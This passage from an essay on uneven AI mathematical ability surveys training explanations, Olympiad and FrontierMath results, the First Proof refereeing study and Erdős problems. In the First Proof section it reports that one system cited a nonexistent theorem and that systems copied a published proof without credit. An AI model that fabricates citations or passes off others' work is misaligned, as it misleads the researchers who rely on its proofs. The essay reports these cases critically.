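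Mathematics also seems to benefit unusually well from training on other subjects. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained the same base model on four domains separately and found a gain of about 20 percentage points on MATH500 whichever domain it used. The gain was only about eight points in Yin and colleagues' tests, so its size depends on the set-up. But performance on logic and puzzles improved mainly when the model trained on them directly. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026), training a seven-billion-parameter model on puzzles alone raised the share of hard olympiad mathematics problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts from 16% to 36%. Models may therefore be strong at mathematics partly because training on other subjects improves their mathematics too.

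Practice also carries over within mathematics. *REASONING GYM* (2025) reports gains of 6.3% in arithmetic and 11.7% in algebra on kinds of problem that the model had not practised. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes training a model to find counterexamples, which are objects that show a general statement to be false, using a separate program for each theorem to check the model's answers. The model scored 55% on MATH500 after learning to imitate worked examples and 65% after reinforcement learning, though neither stage included problems from that test. A checkable reward for one kind of question can raise ability at others, which makes the boundary between strong and weak tasks less sharp than this explanation predicts.

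That boundary also moves as developers find new ways to score answers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that using a language model as the judge brought large gains on mathematics and physics problems that rule-based checkers can't grade. Some tasks without a mechanical checker may therefore not remain weaknesses.

### Training as a limited budget

Checkable rewards may be one case of a more general imbalance. Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, treat training as a limited budget that different abilities share. Each training step uses the gradient to change the network in a direction that reduces its errors. Shu and Wei work out how strongly that change acts on each ability, and call each ability's share of the total its "energy" share. They prove that if a few abilities receive most of the energy, gains will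 be uneven, and that favouring one ability leaves less for the rest unless improving it also improves them.

The central theorem is close to true by definition. Shu and Wei define energy to approximate each ability's gain at that step, so uneven energy almost automatically means uneven gains. They also measure jaggedness by how much the gains differ, not by how much the resulting abilities differ. Training that helped only a system's weakest abilities would therefore count as making it more jagged.

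The theory's five predictions have more content:

- Concentrated energy early in training should forecast a jagged system later, and do so better than the system's size.
- Scaling up without broadening what the training rewards should leave some unevenness.
- Adding a reward for a neglected ability should revive it.
- Penalising concentrated energy should flatten the profile, possibly at some cost to the peaks.
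- Rebalancing should be cheaper when the abilities help each other.

Shu and Wei leave testing these predictions on a trained model to future work. The experiment by Yin and colleagues indirectly supports two of them. When the team replaced half of the mathematics prompts with chat and kept the same reward model, the conversation score rose from 34.3 to 54.0, while the mathematics scores barely changed. This fits the predictions about reviving a neglected ability and about abilities that help each other, though the team did not measure energy.

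The forecast from early training is difficult to make in practice because Shu and Wei's energy is much harder to measure than the size of a gradient. The two quantities are different, and gradient size doesn't seem able to stand in for energy. *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* (2025) found that larger gradients tended to go with larger learning gains within a task, but not across tasks.

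### Where the data is dense

Another possible explanation, based on Gans's model, is that LLMs have read far more about some subjects than others, so their known points lie close together in some regions and far apart elsewhere. Gans's examples of sparse regions include minority languages, specialised technical writing and unusual software. People's experience is also uneven, but the gaps are in different places. For instance, people know from living with cars that they need to bring the car when they take it for repair, but they seldom write this down.

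This is plausible, but Gans assumes it without measuring it. Outsiders can rarely test it on the leading models because they don't know what those models trained on, as Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, points out in the dialogue with Narayanan. More data also doesn't help if the reward doesn't depend on the ability in question. Yin and colleagues compared their models with General-Reasoner, which other researchers had trained on about 230,000 checked questions from many subjects. It scored 30.3 on conversation, about the same as the small model trained on 5,000 checked mathematics problems.

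### An experiment with nothing hidden

One way to get around the secrecy is to build a task so small that every correct answer can be calculated. Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, trained small networks on an artificial game. In each round, the network receives a board of four records, each with a weight in one of five slots. The board is low if the weights in slot 1 total 12 or less, neutral if they total 13 to 23, and high if they total 24 or more. A high board turns a hidden switch on, a low one turns it off, and a neutral one leaves it unchanged. The next board has a 50% chance of being low if the switch is off, and a 50% chance of being high if it is on. In both cases, the other two outcomes have a 25% chance each.

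To predict those probabilities reliably, the network must work out the type of the current board and remember the position of the switch. In the basic version, Tsiokos trained it only on this prediction and never taught it to add up the slots.

The predictions were nearly perfect when averaged over ordinary games. Their error was at most 0.0003 bits, compared with 0.0135 bits for a predictor that uses only the current board. But on histories that Tsiokos built to test the network, the worst predictions were off by about 25 percentage points. The two sets of probabilities differ by the same amount, so we would expect this error from a network that had the switch in the wrong position.

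Tsiokos then tested how much of the addition the networks had learned during training. A simple classifier could read the slot-1 total from a trained network's internal state on 97–98% of boards, up from 26–37% before training. For the other four slots, which don't affect the prediction, its accuracy fell from 24–37% to 5–10%. The accuracy of a more flexible classifier fell less, from about 60% to 38%, so the information was harder to read but had not vanished.

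Even in slot 1, the networks were unreliable when the total was close to a cutoff. In a later round of training with longer histories, three networks misread the type of a board a combined 473 times, and 433 of those errors were on boards with a slot-1 total within one of a cutoff. Such boards make up only 3.8% of possible boards. A person who added up the weights would find a total of 13 no harder to classify than 18.

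Gaps in the training data were part of the problem, but Tsiokos found other causes as well. Extra training on boards at the cutoffs did not consistently cure the misreadings. Several comparisons also kept the training data identical and changed only one other thing, with three networks in each condition:

- **Connection.** Tsiokos trained networks to output the slot totals as well as the prediction. They made 331, 725 and 637 misreadings. When those totals also fed into the prediction, the numbers fell to 117, 43 and 39.
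- **Format.** Tsiokos supplied the exact totals to other networks. With a separate input for each possible total, they made 0, 0 and 2 misreadings. With each total as a fraction of the maximum, they made 317, 121 and 10.
- **Forgetting.** Tsiokos took networks that computed the totals perfectly and trained them further on the prediction alone. After a single update, they gave the right totals for only 393, 5 and 518 of 1,555 test sequences. Smaller updates did much less damage, and blocking this training from reaching the part that computed the totals prevented it.

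These results contradict the assumption in Gans's model that a system always makes full use of the information it contains. A network can contain the right information and still fail to use it in its answer. If this also happens in LLMs, it would help explain why an LLM can apply a fact in one question but not in a similar one.

The evidence for LLMs is still indirect, because these networks had only about 40,000 parameters and learned one game. Tsiokos also did not measure how often the worst failures would occur in ordinary play, and could not find the cause of 19 of the 42 errors examined in networks from the later round. Of the other 23 errors, 20 involved a misread board and three a failure to carry the switch forward.

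### Cheap errors and repeated attempts

Two tasks can look very different even when the system is equally good at both, because a mistake matters more in one than in the other. Narayanan argues that this explains much of where AI agents were and weren't useful in 2025. OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a report, was more useful than an agent that shops online, because a reader can ignore a bad paragraph but a wrong purchase costs money. On the original bridge in Gans's model, a user who accepts an error of 2 can rely on the system for every task, while one who accepts only 1 can rely on it for 43% of them.

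Cheap errors also let a system try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a single attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 99.4%. If a single attempt has a 0.1% chance, that figure is only 9.5%. Repeated attempts can therefore turn a small difference in ability into a very large difference in results.

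This requires some way to recognise the correct attempt, such as a proof checker. It also requires p to be above zero, and on many hard problems it may be close to zero. In the experiment with puzzles, the model solved only 16% of the olympiad problems in 32 attempts before its training. With an independent 5% chance per attempt on every problem, it would have solved about 81%, so its chance on most of them must have been far lower.

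Mathematicians often describe the possible next steps in looking for a proof as a search tree. Trying every branch quickly becomes impossible, so a searcher has to drop unpromising ones early. The mathematician Timothy Gowers bases an argument about AI's strengths on this pruning.

Longer thinking might instead even out a system's abilities. Gans treats it as extra evidence about the answer, with a noise variance s that is the same for every task. A local error of v then falls to vs/(v + s). With s equal to 1, errors of 2 and 0.5 fall to 0.67 and 0.33, so the larger error is twice the smaller one instead of four times. But if thinking reduces every error by the same proportion, the ratio doesn't change. Gans doesn't test which assumption is more accurate. The answer presumably depends on whether a system can reason well about subjects it knows little about.

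### Missing abilities

A single weakness can affect tasks that otherwise have little in common. Reading a clock and deciding whether two lines cross both depend on vision, for example, so a flaw in how a model handles images would affect both. Limited memory may be another such weakness. An LLM's parameters normally stay fixed once its training ends, so it doesn't get better at a job with practice the way a new employee would. Notes can carry information from one session to the next, but they have to contain what the model will need.

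Cotra argues that unreliable AI agents may lack just one or two general abilities, particularly noticing their own errors and learning from little data. Suppose a task has 100 steps, any uncorrected mistake ruins it, and the system gets each step right 98% of the time. It will finish the task correctly only 13% of the time. If it also catches and fixes nine in ten of its mistakes, its success rate rises to 82%. So one missing ability could make a system look weak at every long task, even if it is excellent at each step.

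The evidence for this explanation is mostly examples. Narayanan used to play rock-paper-scissors with each new model, letting it move first and winning every time. One model attributed this to his skill at "reading robot minds", apparently without realising that the players should move simultaneously. Models have changed a great deal since that conversation in April 2025. Learning from little data is also hard to measure, because testers must be sure the model doesn't already know the material. Cotra had looked for a good benchmark without finding one. Narayanan mentioned a test in which a model learns a language from a phrasebook, but Cotra found it unsatisfying because the goal fell short of fluency.

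### What each cause predicts for mathematics

All these causes could operate at once, but each would produce a different pattern within mathematics. The last row of the table assumes that Tsiokos's results carry over to LLMs.

| Cause | Where AI should do best | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable rewards | Problems with a final answer or a formal proof | Equal success at inventing useful concepts |
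| Dense data | Fields with a large literature, and problems close to solved ones | Equal success in obscure fields |
| Cheap attempts | Questions where a try is quick and a correct one is easy to recognise | Little benefit from more attempts |
| Missing abilities | Short problems that need no diagrams | Equal success on long projects and visual problems |
| Poor use of knowledge | No particular field, with failures scattered among successes | Failures that persist after rewording or a reminder of a known fact |

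Many problems have several of these advantages at once, so a list of AI's successes won't show which ones were responsible. A search for a counterexample in a popular field, for example, may have a checkable answer, a large literature and attempts that take little compute. Comparisons that hold some of these advantages constant would be better evidence. If AI is much better at counterexamples than at proofs within one field, the amount of literature on that field can't be the reason. If it does better in a popular field than in an obscure one on questions that are equally easy to check, data is a more likely explanation than rewards. Lean makes some of these comparisons harder, because it can check any proof that somebody has written in its language.

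None of the causes directly involves how hard people find a problem. If these are the main causes, difficulty for people should predict AI's success in mathematics only to the extent that the problems people find hard also have little written about them, answers that are difficult to check, or solutions that take many steps.

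## Whether what is hard for people is hard for AI in mathematics

Problems with known answers are good for testing whether AI fails where people struggle, because both can attempt the same problems and be marked on the same scale. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, how hard people found a problem seemed to predict AI's results almost perfectly.

### The problem that stopped nearly everyone

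Olympiad contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems, each worth seven points and requiring a full proof. In July 2025, experimental systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42, with full marks on the first five problems and none on the sixth. The Olympiad's coordinators graded the solutions from Google DeepMind (2025). OpenAI's system worked within the contestants' time limits and without tools, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025). It gave no answer to the sixth problem, and three former medallists graded its proofs for the other five.

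Most contestants did no better on that problem. Willison (2025) reports in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that six of the 630 contestants got full marks and another 55 got some credit, which leaves about 90% with zero. The mathematician Vince Vatter notes in *The spiky mathematical intelligence of LLMs* that the two systems tied with 46 contestants, all of whom did nearly perfectly on the first five problems and scored at most one point on the sixth.

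Problem 6 is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles, of any size, that can be placed without overlaps on a 2025 × 2025 grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. An obvious method is to leave the diagonal uncovered and fill the rest of each row with a strip on either side. The first and last rows need only one strip each, so this takes 2 × 2025 − 2 = 4,048 tiles. *IMO 2025 Solution Notes* (Evan Chen, 2025) gives the minimum as 2,112.

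A 4 × 4 grid shows how to save tiles. The obvious method takes six, but five are enough. Each letter below marks a tile, and each dot marks an uncovered square:

```
A . B B
A E E .
. E E C
D D . C
```

The best arrangement on the full grid repeats this pinwheel, with 44² = 1,936 square tiles and 176 smaller pieces around the edge. A contestant had to find the pattern and then prove that no other arrangement could use fewer tiles. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) says the problem required abstraction, creativity and a long chain of steps all at once, and infers from the marking that no LLM even found the right number of tiles.

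### Why the match proved little

Chen, who coaches the American team, rates the difficulty of Olympiad problems in steps of five, up to 50. *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)* (Chen, 2025) puts a typical medium problem at 25. The first five problems of 2025 rated 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15, and the sixth rated 50. The Olympiad usually has two hard problems, but in 2025 it had one extremely hard problem and none rated between 25 and 50. The results are therefore consistent with either a clean cut-off anywhere in that range or a jagged frontier within it. Google's earlier AlphaProof system, which wrote its proofs in Lean, had solved a 2024 problem rated 40 but failed on one rated 35.

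AI also had surprising trouble with the easiest problem of 2025, Problem 1. In it, n lines must together cover every point in a triangle of points with n along each side. Contestants must find how many of the lines can be "sunny", meaning not parallel to any side of the triangle. The solution depends on noticing that one of the lines must run along a side if n is at least 4. The edge of the triangle has 3(n − 1) points, and a line that doesn't run along a side can hit at most two of them. Without a line along a side, the n lines would cover at most 2n edge points, which is too few. Removing the line along the side leaves the same question for a smaller triangle, so a contestant can keep shrinking the triangle until n is 3 and check the few remaining cases by hand.

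Google's and OpenAI's systems both proved this, but they needed paragraphs of algebra for a step that takes Chen a sentence. MathArena, a project that tests models on new contests, found that none of the publicly available models it tried solved problem 1. Yet the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved problem 3, which people found the hardest of the first five. Epoch AI attributes the trouble with problem 1 to weak spatial intuition. People found problem 1 the easiest and problem 6 the hardest, but both involve arranging shapes on a grid, so the kind of problem might have mattered as much as its difficulty.

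### The 2026 Olympiad

A year later, systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and RedNote got full marks on all six problems of the 2026 Olympiad in Shanghai. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) reports that the companies received the problems after the contestants had finished, and that RedNote submitted its solutions to the organisers for grading. Seven of the 666 contestants also got full marks. An investor gave the problems to four other models, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported a perfect score for each.

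The new problems were hard for people. The threshold for a gold medal was 29 points, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026), compared with 35 the year before. In problem 3, for example, on which the median contestant scored zero, two players each mark up to n cuts on a stick and then take turns choosing pieces. Chen's *IMO 2026 Solution Notes* (2026) shows that the first player can guarantee a share of 2ⁿ/(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1) by dividing the stick in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4 and so on. Like the tiling problem, this requires finding a non-obvious arrangement and proving that no other is better.

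Models with perfect scores can't show which problems are harder for AI, so weaker models are more informative here. *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026), by Cline, a company that makes a coding tool, gives scores on each problem for eight models of varying strength. The table compares their averages with the median contestant and with the averages of two strong national teams. The American scores are from the official IMO results (2026).

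| Points out of 7 | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median contestant | 7 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| British team | 7.0 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 7.0 | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| American team | 7.0 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 7.0 | 6.3 | 5.0 |
| Eight AI models | 7.0 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The models struggled with the same three problems as the students. Seven of the eight models lost no points on the other three problems, and the exception was the smallest model. How hard a problem was for students predicted these results better than its subject did. The three difficult problems were about geometry, a game and a sequence of whole numbers. Problem 4 was also a game, about cutting up triangles, but nearly every model solved it, as did most students.

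The scores are rough. Cline kept each model's best of several attempts at each problem and used other AI models as graders. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, scored 35 in this test but 42 in the investor's. Still, neither keeping the best attempt nor using AI graders would obviously make the models lose points on the same questions as people.

### An easy proof and an advanced one

In September 2025, between the two Olympiads, Vatter described a very different pattern. One example, a problem for first-year students, was to prove that any n + 1 numbers chosen from 1, 2, …, 2n + 1 include two that are relatively prime, meaning they share no divisor except 1.

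Vatter gave this to ChatGPT-5-Instant, a fast model that answers without long reasoning. It correctly used the fact that consecutive numbers are relatively prime, and it usually split the numbers into the groups {1, 2}, {3, 4}, …, {2n − 1, 2n} and {2n + 1}. It then applied the pigeonhole principle, which says that if there are more objects than boxes, some box must hold at least two. But there are n + 1 chosen numbers and n + 1 groups, so each group could contain exactly one chosen number.

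Sometimes the model left out the last group. At other times it tried to fill the gap with the claim that 2n + 1 is relatively prime to every even number because it is odd. That is false, since 9 and 6 are both divisible by 3. In dozens of attempts, Vatter never saw the model finish the proof. One easy repair is to use the groups {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5}, …, {2n, 2n + 1}. Any two numbers in the same group are still relatively prime, and there are now only n groups, so the pigeonhole principle applies.

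Vatter also asked the model what proportion of prime numbers can be written as x² + 3y², where x and y are whole numbers. For example, 7 = 2² + 3 × 1² and 13 = 1² + 3 × 2², but 5 and 11 can't be written this way. Most students would need years of university mathematics to answer with a proof. The model correctly answered one half and gave a good outline of a proof.

We can check that answer. A square leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 3, so x² + 3y² does too. A prime of this form must therefore be either 3 or one more than a multiple of 3. The harder part is to show that every prime that is one more than a multiple of 3 has this form, for which the model used the Eisenstein integers, an extension of the ordinary whole numbers in which such primes split into factors. In the long run, half of all primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and half leave 2, so the proportion is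 one half. (The model cited Dirichlet's theorem for this last step. The kind of proportion that Vatter asked for strictly requires a later, stronger version of the theorem, but the answer is the same.)

A person who could write the second proof would almost never make the mistake in the first. The model may have read the second proof many times, since it is standard textbook material, but exposure alone doesn't explain the difference, because a correct solution to the easier problem had also been online for over a decade. The advanced problem has a well-known route to the answer, while solving the easier one requires noticing that an almost correct argument doesn't work.

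Both examples come from one fast model, and even at the time a slower version did better. ChatGPT-5-Thinking usually began with the same flawed proof, found the mistake, failed to repair it, and then succeeded with another approach. By July 2026, the best models could write complete proofs of six much harder problems, which would be impossible if they regularly confused "odd" with "relatively prime". Most of the remaining failures in the 2026 tests were of other kinds. Cheaper models still lost many points on the hardest Olympiad problems, and even Claude Fable 5 dropped a point on the stick problem in Cline's test. The leading models' clearest failures were on research questions.

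### What reviewers saw in 2025

Reviews of individual models from 2025, which later models have overtaken, help explain how they could be both so strong and so weak. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* found that xAI's model was good at long calculations and at using background knowledge, but had little spatial intuition or creativity.

One contest problem rotates the parabola y = x² − 4 by 60° about the origin and asks where the old and new curves meet in the fourth quadrant. Grok 4, like other models, found the equation of the rotated curve, substituted the original and solved a fourth-degree equation. Symmetry gives a shorter method. Because the parabola is symmetric about the y-axis, the rotation has the same effect on it as a reflection in the line y = −√3x. The meeting point lies on that line, so x² + √3x − 4 = 0 and x = (√19 − √3)/2. A student might run out of time on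 the longer method, but a model can carry it out reliably, so a problem that is hard for people because the direct calculation is long may be easy for AI.

Some problems have no such calculation. Epoch AI gave Gemini 2.5 Deep Think a 2024 Olympiad problem in which a snail has to cross a board of 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns. Every row except the first and last hides one monster, and no column has more than one. The snail goes back to the start whenever it meets a monster, but it remembers where the monster was. Trying the columns one by one could take 2,023 attempts, but a clever route guarantees success within three. Deep Think failed to prove this in ten tries. In four, it gave the right answer of three, but the strategy it described didn't work.

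The evidence that creativity was the obstacle is weaker than this example suggests. FrontierMath, the benchmark of new expert-level problems with short answers, includes its authors' ratings of most problems for background knowledge, precision and creativity. Deep Think did worse on problems rated higher for background (a correlation of −0.22) and precision (−0.24), but the correlation for creativity was only −0.09, which could easily be chance. Even precision, which had the strongest correlation, accounts for only about 6% of the variation in results.

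Epoch AI suggests that knowledge can replace creativity. A problem's author may think it needs a new idea when the idea is already in the mathematical literature, and a model trained on far more than any mathematician has read may be able to supply it. A creativity rating then measures how original the solution would be for a person, which may have little to do with how original it has to be for an LLM.

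### FrontierMath from 2% to 94%

FrontierMath also shows how quickly AI became able to handle problems that are hard for specialists. Its main set, Tiers 1–3, ranges from advanced undergraduate work to early research. Tier 4, which Epoch AI added in 2025, has 50 harder research-level problems.

Scientific American reports that the best models solved less than 2% of the benchmark's problems when it appeared in November 2024. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* puts the figure at 24% after results for OpenAI's o3 were released, and at 40.7% at the end of 2025. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts it at 94% by September 2026.

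| Date | Best score | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Under 2% | Original set, now Tiers 1–3 |
| Start of 2025, with o3 | 24% | Tiers 1–3 |
| October 2025, Deep Think | 29% | Tiers 1–3 |
| October 2025, Deep Think | 10% | Tier 4 |
| End of 2025 | 40.7% | Tiers 1–3 |
| September 2026 | 94% | Presumably Tiers 1–3 |

The last row probably covers Tiers 1–3, since Todd compares the score with a forecast from March 2025, before Tier 4 was ready. The scores come from different testing set-ups, so the smaller differences between scores mean little.

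On FrontierMath, problems that people consider harder tended to be solved later. In October 2025, Deep Think solved about half of the easiest tier, a smaller share of each of the next two, and a tenth of Tier 4. The last problems to be solved were therefore mostly research-level, particularly those that needed specialised knowledge and precise work over many steps. Nearly all FrontierMath problems are private, so outsiders can't tell what the 6% that remain unsolved have in common.

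The order was far from strict, though. According to Epoch AI, models had together solved 57% of the problems at least once by October 2025, about twice Deep Think's score in a single run. If every model could solve all the problems up to some level of difficulty and none above it, the models together would have solved no more than the best one alone. Some of the gap comes from luck over repeated attempts, but the models may also have different strengths.

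Scores on FrontierMath also don't show that a model could have proved its answers. On a public sample problem, Deep Think sometimes worked out small cases, guessed a formula from the pattern and used it to get the right answer. The problems are meant to prevent this, but a test that checks only final answers can't rule it out. For a person, the hard part of such a problem may be finding out why the formula holds, a step the model can skip.

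### Where the prediction breaks

How hard people find a problem predicts AI's results best when the problems being compared are hard for similar reasons. Olympiad problems all use school mathematics, require proofs and have the same time limit, so the harder ones are mostly harder because the idea is more difficult to find and carry through. The 2026 scores suggest that this is difficult for AI too. The prediction is less accurate when a problem is hard for people because it requires a lot of knowledge or calculation, or easy for them because they can picture it.

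Knowledge matters most in comparisons between groups of problems. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a contest at MIT in which eight teams of strong students and specialists tried 23 FrontierMath problems, with internet access. OpenAI's o4-mini solved more problems than the average team but fewer than the teams did combined. Some problems were hard for a team only because nobody on it knew the subject. A specialist and a graduate student from another field could therefore disagree about whether an AI system had solved a difficult problem.

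Zhang, Petrui and colleagues (2025), in *RealMath*, found something similar with questions from recent research papers. They turned theorems into 633 questions with exact answers, and o3 answered 49% correctly. Models generally did better on these than on contests and benchmarks that experts had designed to be difficult. The label "research-level" may reflect the training a person needs to understand a question more than how hard it is to answer. The result applies only to a narrow kind of research question. Fewer than 3% of the theorems in one batch of papers had a suitable answer, and the models did not have to prove their answers.

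The paper also reports that o3's accuracy fell from 97.5% on easy questions to 27.9% on hard ones. Zhang and colleagues defined difficulty by how well older models had done, so the drop shows that models tend to struggle with the same questions as other models. It isn't strong evidence for a smooth frontier, because it doesn't compare what is hard for models with what is hard for people.

By late 2026, the best models made so few mistakes on problems with known answers that tests using such problems could no longer reveal much about their weaknesses. New research questions could still reveal them. In June, the best model got six or seven out of ten in the second round of First Proof, according to *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026).

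## Success rates in research mathematics and what they are out of

A list of solved problems doesn't show how often a system succeeds. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to ten problems on which nobody had advanced the main result for at least a decade. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI put the cost at less than $2,000 per problem but did not say how many others it had tried and failed to solve at that cost. Ten solutions from 12 attempts would mean the model could solve most problems of this kind, while ten from 2,000 would mean it could solve one in 200.

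A success rate is the number of problems solved divided by the number tried, so comparing fields requires both numbers for each field. Suppose a company announces 30 results in combinatorics and five in topology. If it tried 600 problems in combinatorics and 50 in topology, its model had a higher success rate in topology (10% versus 5%), despite producing fewer results there. Similarly, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* says that the best AI results of 2026 prove that AI can contribute to research mathematics, but don't show how common such contributions are among problems that mathematicians care about.

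The number of successes can also be misleading. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that OpenAI faced a backlash in October 2025 after some of its researchers promoted mathematical breakthroughs by GPT-5. The model had found existing solutions to problems that a website listed as open, which was a useful literature search but solved nothing new.

### First Proof

First Proof is a series of tests run by mathematicians, in which the number of questions is fixed in advance. Researchers contribute questions from their own work whose answers they have found but not published. Each question therefore has a proof, but no model can have had access to it.

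In the first round, in February 2026, the organisers published ten problems whose proofs ran to at most five pages and gave everyone a week to try them. They did not control how people used AI and did not formally grade the answers. OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) rates five of the model's proofs (for problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) as very likely correct and takes back an earlier claim to have solved problem 2. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, and for some problems they picked the best of a few attempts. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician and one of the organisers, roughly estimated that AI solved six to eight of the ten problems (Johnson, *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, 2026). According to Howlett, the companies' internal efforts did far better than their public models.

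The second round, in June, was much stricter. The organisers ran four systems themselves, without human help and with a limit of 24 hours (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three were harnesses, programs that call public models many times to attempt a problem, criticise the attempt and try again. ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, and Moonshot, from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), mainly used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Princeton's Momus used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

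Thirty specialists refereed the 39 solutions. (ProofCouncil produced nothing for problem 6 because of a technical fault.) At least two of them read each proof, and random animal names hid which system had written it. They could call a proof essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. A proof passed if it was graded essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. An error counted as minor if the referee trusted a specialist to fix it without further review.

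| Problem and field | Human effort, as the contributors describe it | ProofCouncil | Moonshot | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Momus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability theory | Several days | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 2. Discrete geometry | Quick with an earlier paper, perhaps years without it | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 3. Discrete probability | Hard to judge | Minor | Reject | Reject | Reject |
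| 4. Metric geometry | Two weeks at a third of working time | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 5. Stochastic equations | Four to five weeks | Flawless | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 6. Lattice theory | Four to five months | None | Flawless | Flawless | Reject |
| 7. Combinatorial topology | A few hours | Flawless | Minor | Flawless | Minor |
| 8. Matroids | Within reach of an advanced graduate student | Reject | Major | Reject | Reject |
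| 9. Algebraic combinatorics | Short once one knows the trick | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 10. Von Neumann algebras | Two or three weeks for a graduate student | Major | Reject | Major | Reject |

Seven of the ten problems received a passing solution from at least one system, and 17 of the 39 solutions passed. The time people needed for a problem was a poor guide to whether a system could solve it. Problem 6 came out of four to five months of serious work by two mathematicians, though they spent part of that time on a larger conjecture. Two systems solved it essentially flawlessly. Problem 4 took the geometer Larry Guth the equivalent of three or four full working days, and no system made substantial progress on it. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's attempted proof cited an earlier paper by Guth for a theorem identical to the statement it had to prove, but the paper contains no such theorem.

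The results don't show a clear pattern by field either. Three systems passed the discrete geometry problem, but none passed the one in metric geometry. Three passed in algebraic combinatorics, but none passed the matroid problem, which is also largely combinatorial. With only one problem from each field, nobody can tell whether a system that failed is weak in the field or only failed on that question.

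Problem 2 fits the idea that AI does best on problems close to work it has read. It concerns how short a strip of paper can be, relative to its width, and still form a Möbius band (a loop with a half-twist). Richard Schwartz, who contributed the problem, had published a solution to a closely related one in 2025. All three systems that succeeded adapted his proof, sometimes line by line and with its labels, and none properly credited it. The systems that passed problems 2 and 7 drew no figures, though the referees considered figures necessary or normal in those subjects. That counts against the prediction that AI should do worst where people rely on diagrams.

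A pass did not always mean a complete answer. In problem 3, some weights add up to 1, and a biased coin with probability p of heads decides whether to keep each weight. The question is for which p the kept weights always have a chance of at least p of totalling at least p. The claim fails for p = 0.4 and three equal weights, for example. Keeping one weight gives only a third, so at least two must stay, and the chance of that is

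3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352

which is less than 0.4. ProofCouncil correctly ruled out every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. For smaller p, it proved the claim only for certain fractions, such as 1/3 and 1/4. The contributors had proved it for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶ by connecting it to a conjecture almost 40 years old, a connection that no system made. They suspect that a complete answer may be as hard as the conjecture. The referees passed ProofCouncil's solution because its mathematics was correct and new.

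The number of passes also depended on how much each team spent.

| System | Passed | Total cost | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 6 of 9 | $3,186 | $531 |
| Moonshot | 5 of 10 | $4,799 | $960 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $117 | $23 |
| Momus | 1 of 10 | $1,014 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil earned a pass on one more problem than ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, at 27 times the cost. Abouzaid and colleagues think it would probably have earned a pass on problem 6 too without the fault. Technical problems also disrupted the Momus run, so its score is weak evidence of Gemini's ability.

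Two choices by the organisers affect these rates in opposite directions. Before the test, contributors gave candidate problems to several leading models for up to 30 minutes, and those models solved none of the ten finalists. This made the set harder than a random sample of such questions. But each problem was also known to have a proof of at most eight pages, and no real open problem comes with that guarantee. The set is also small, so five passes out of ten are statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 19% and 81%.

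### Why the Erdős problems fell early

The largest public record of AI's performance on open problems covers questions posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. The mathematician Thomas Bloom lists 1,217 of them on his website. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counted 652 as unsolved in September 2026. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes answers to Erdős problems as AI's greatest mathematical successes.

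One reason is that people had put uneven effort into the Erdős problems. Some became central to subfields. Many others attracted little attention and, as Epoch AI notes, eventually needed only a modest effort from a person or an AI system to solve. An Erdős problem can stay open for 60 years because it is extremely hard or because hardly anyone has tried it, so its age is a bad measure of h, its difficulty for people.

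The problems are also short. The best known of those that AI has solved, the unit distance problem of 1946, is to find the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points on a flat surface. For four points the answer is five, which two equilateral triangles with a shared side achieve. A model needs almost no definitions to start on such a problem, and the statement is easy to write in Lean. In Problem 7 of First Proof, by contrast, just defining the object in question takes about half a page.

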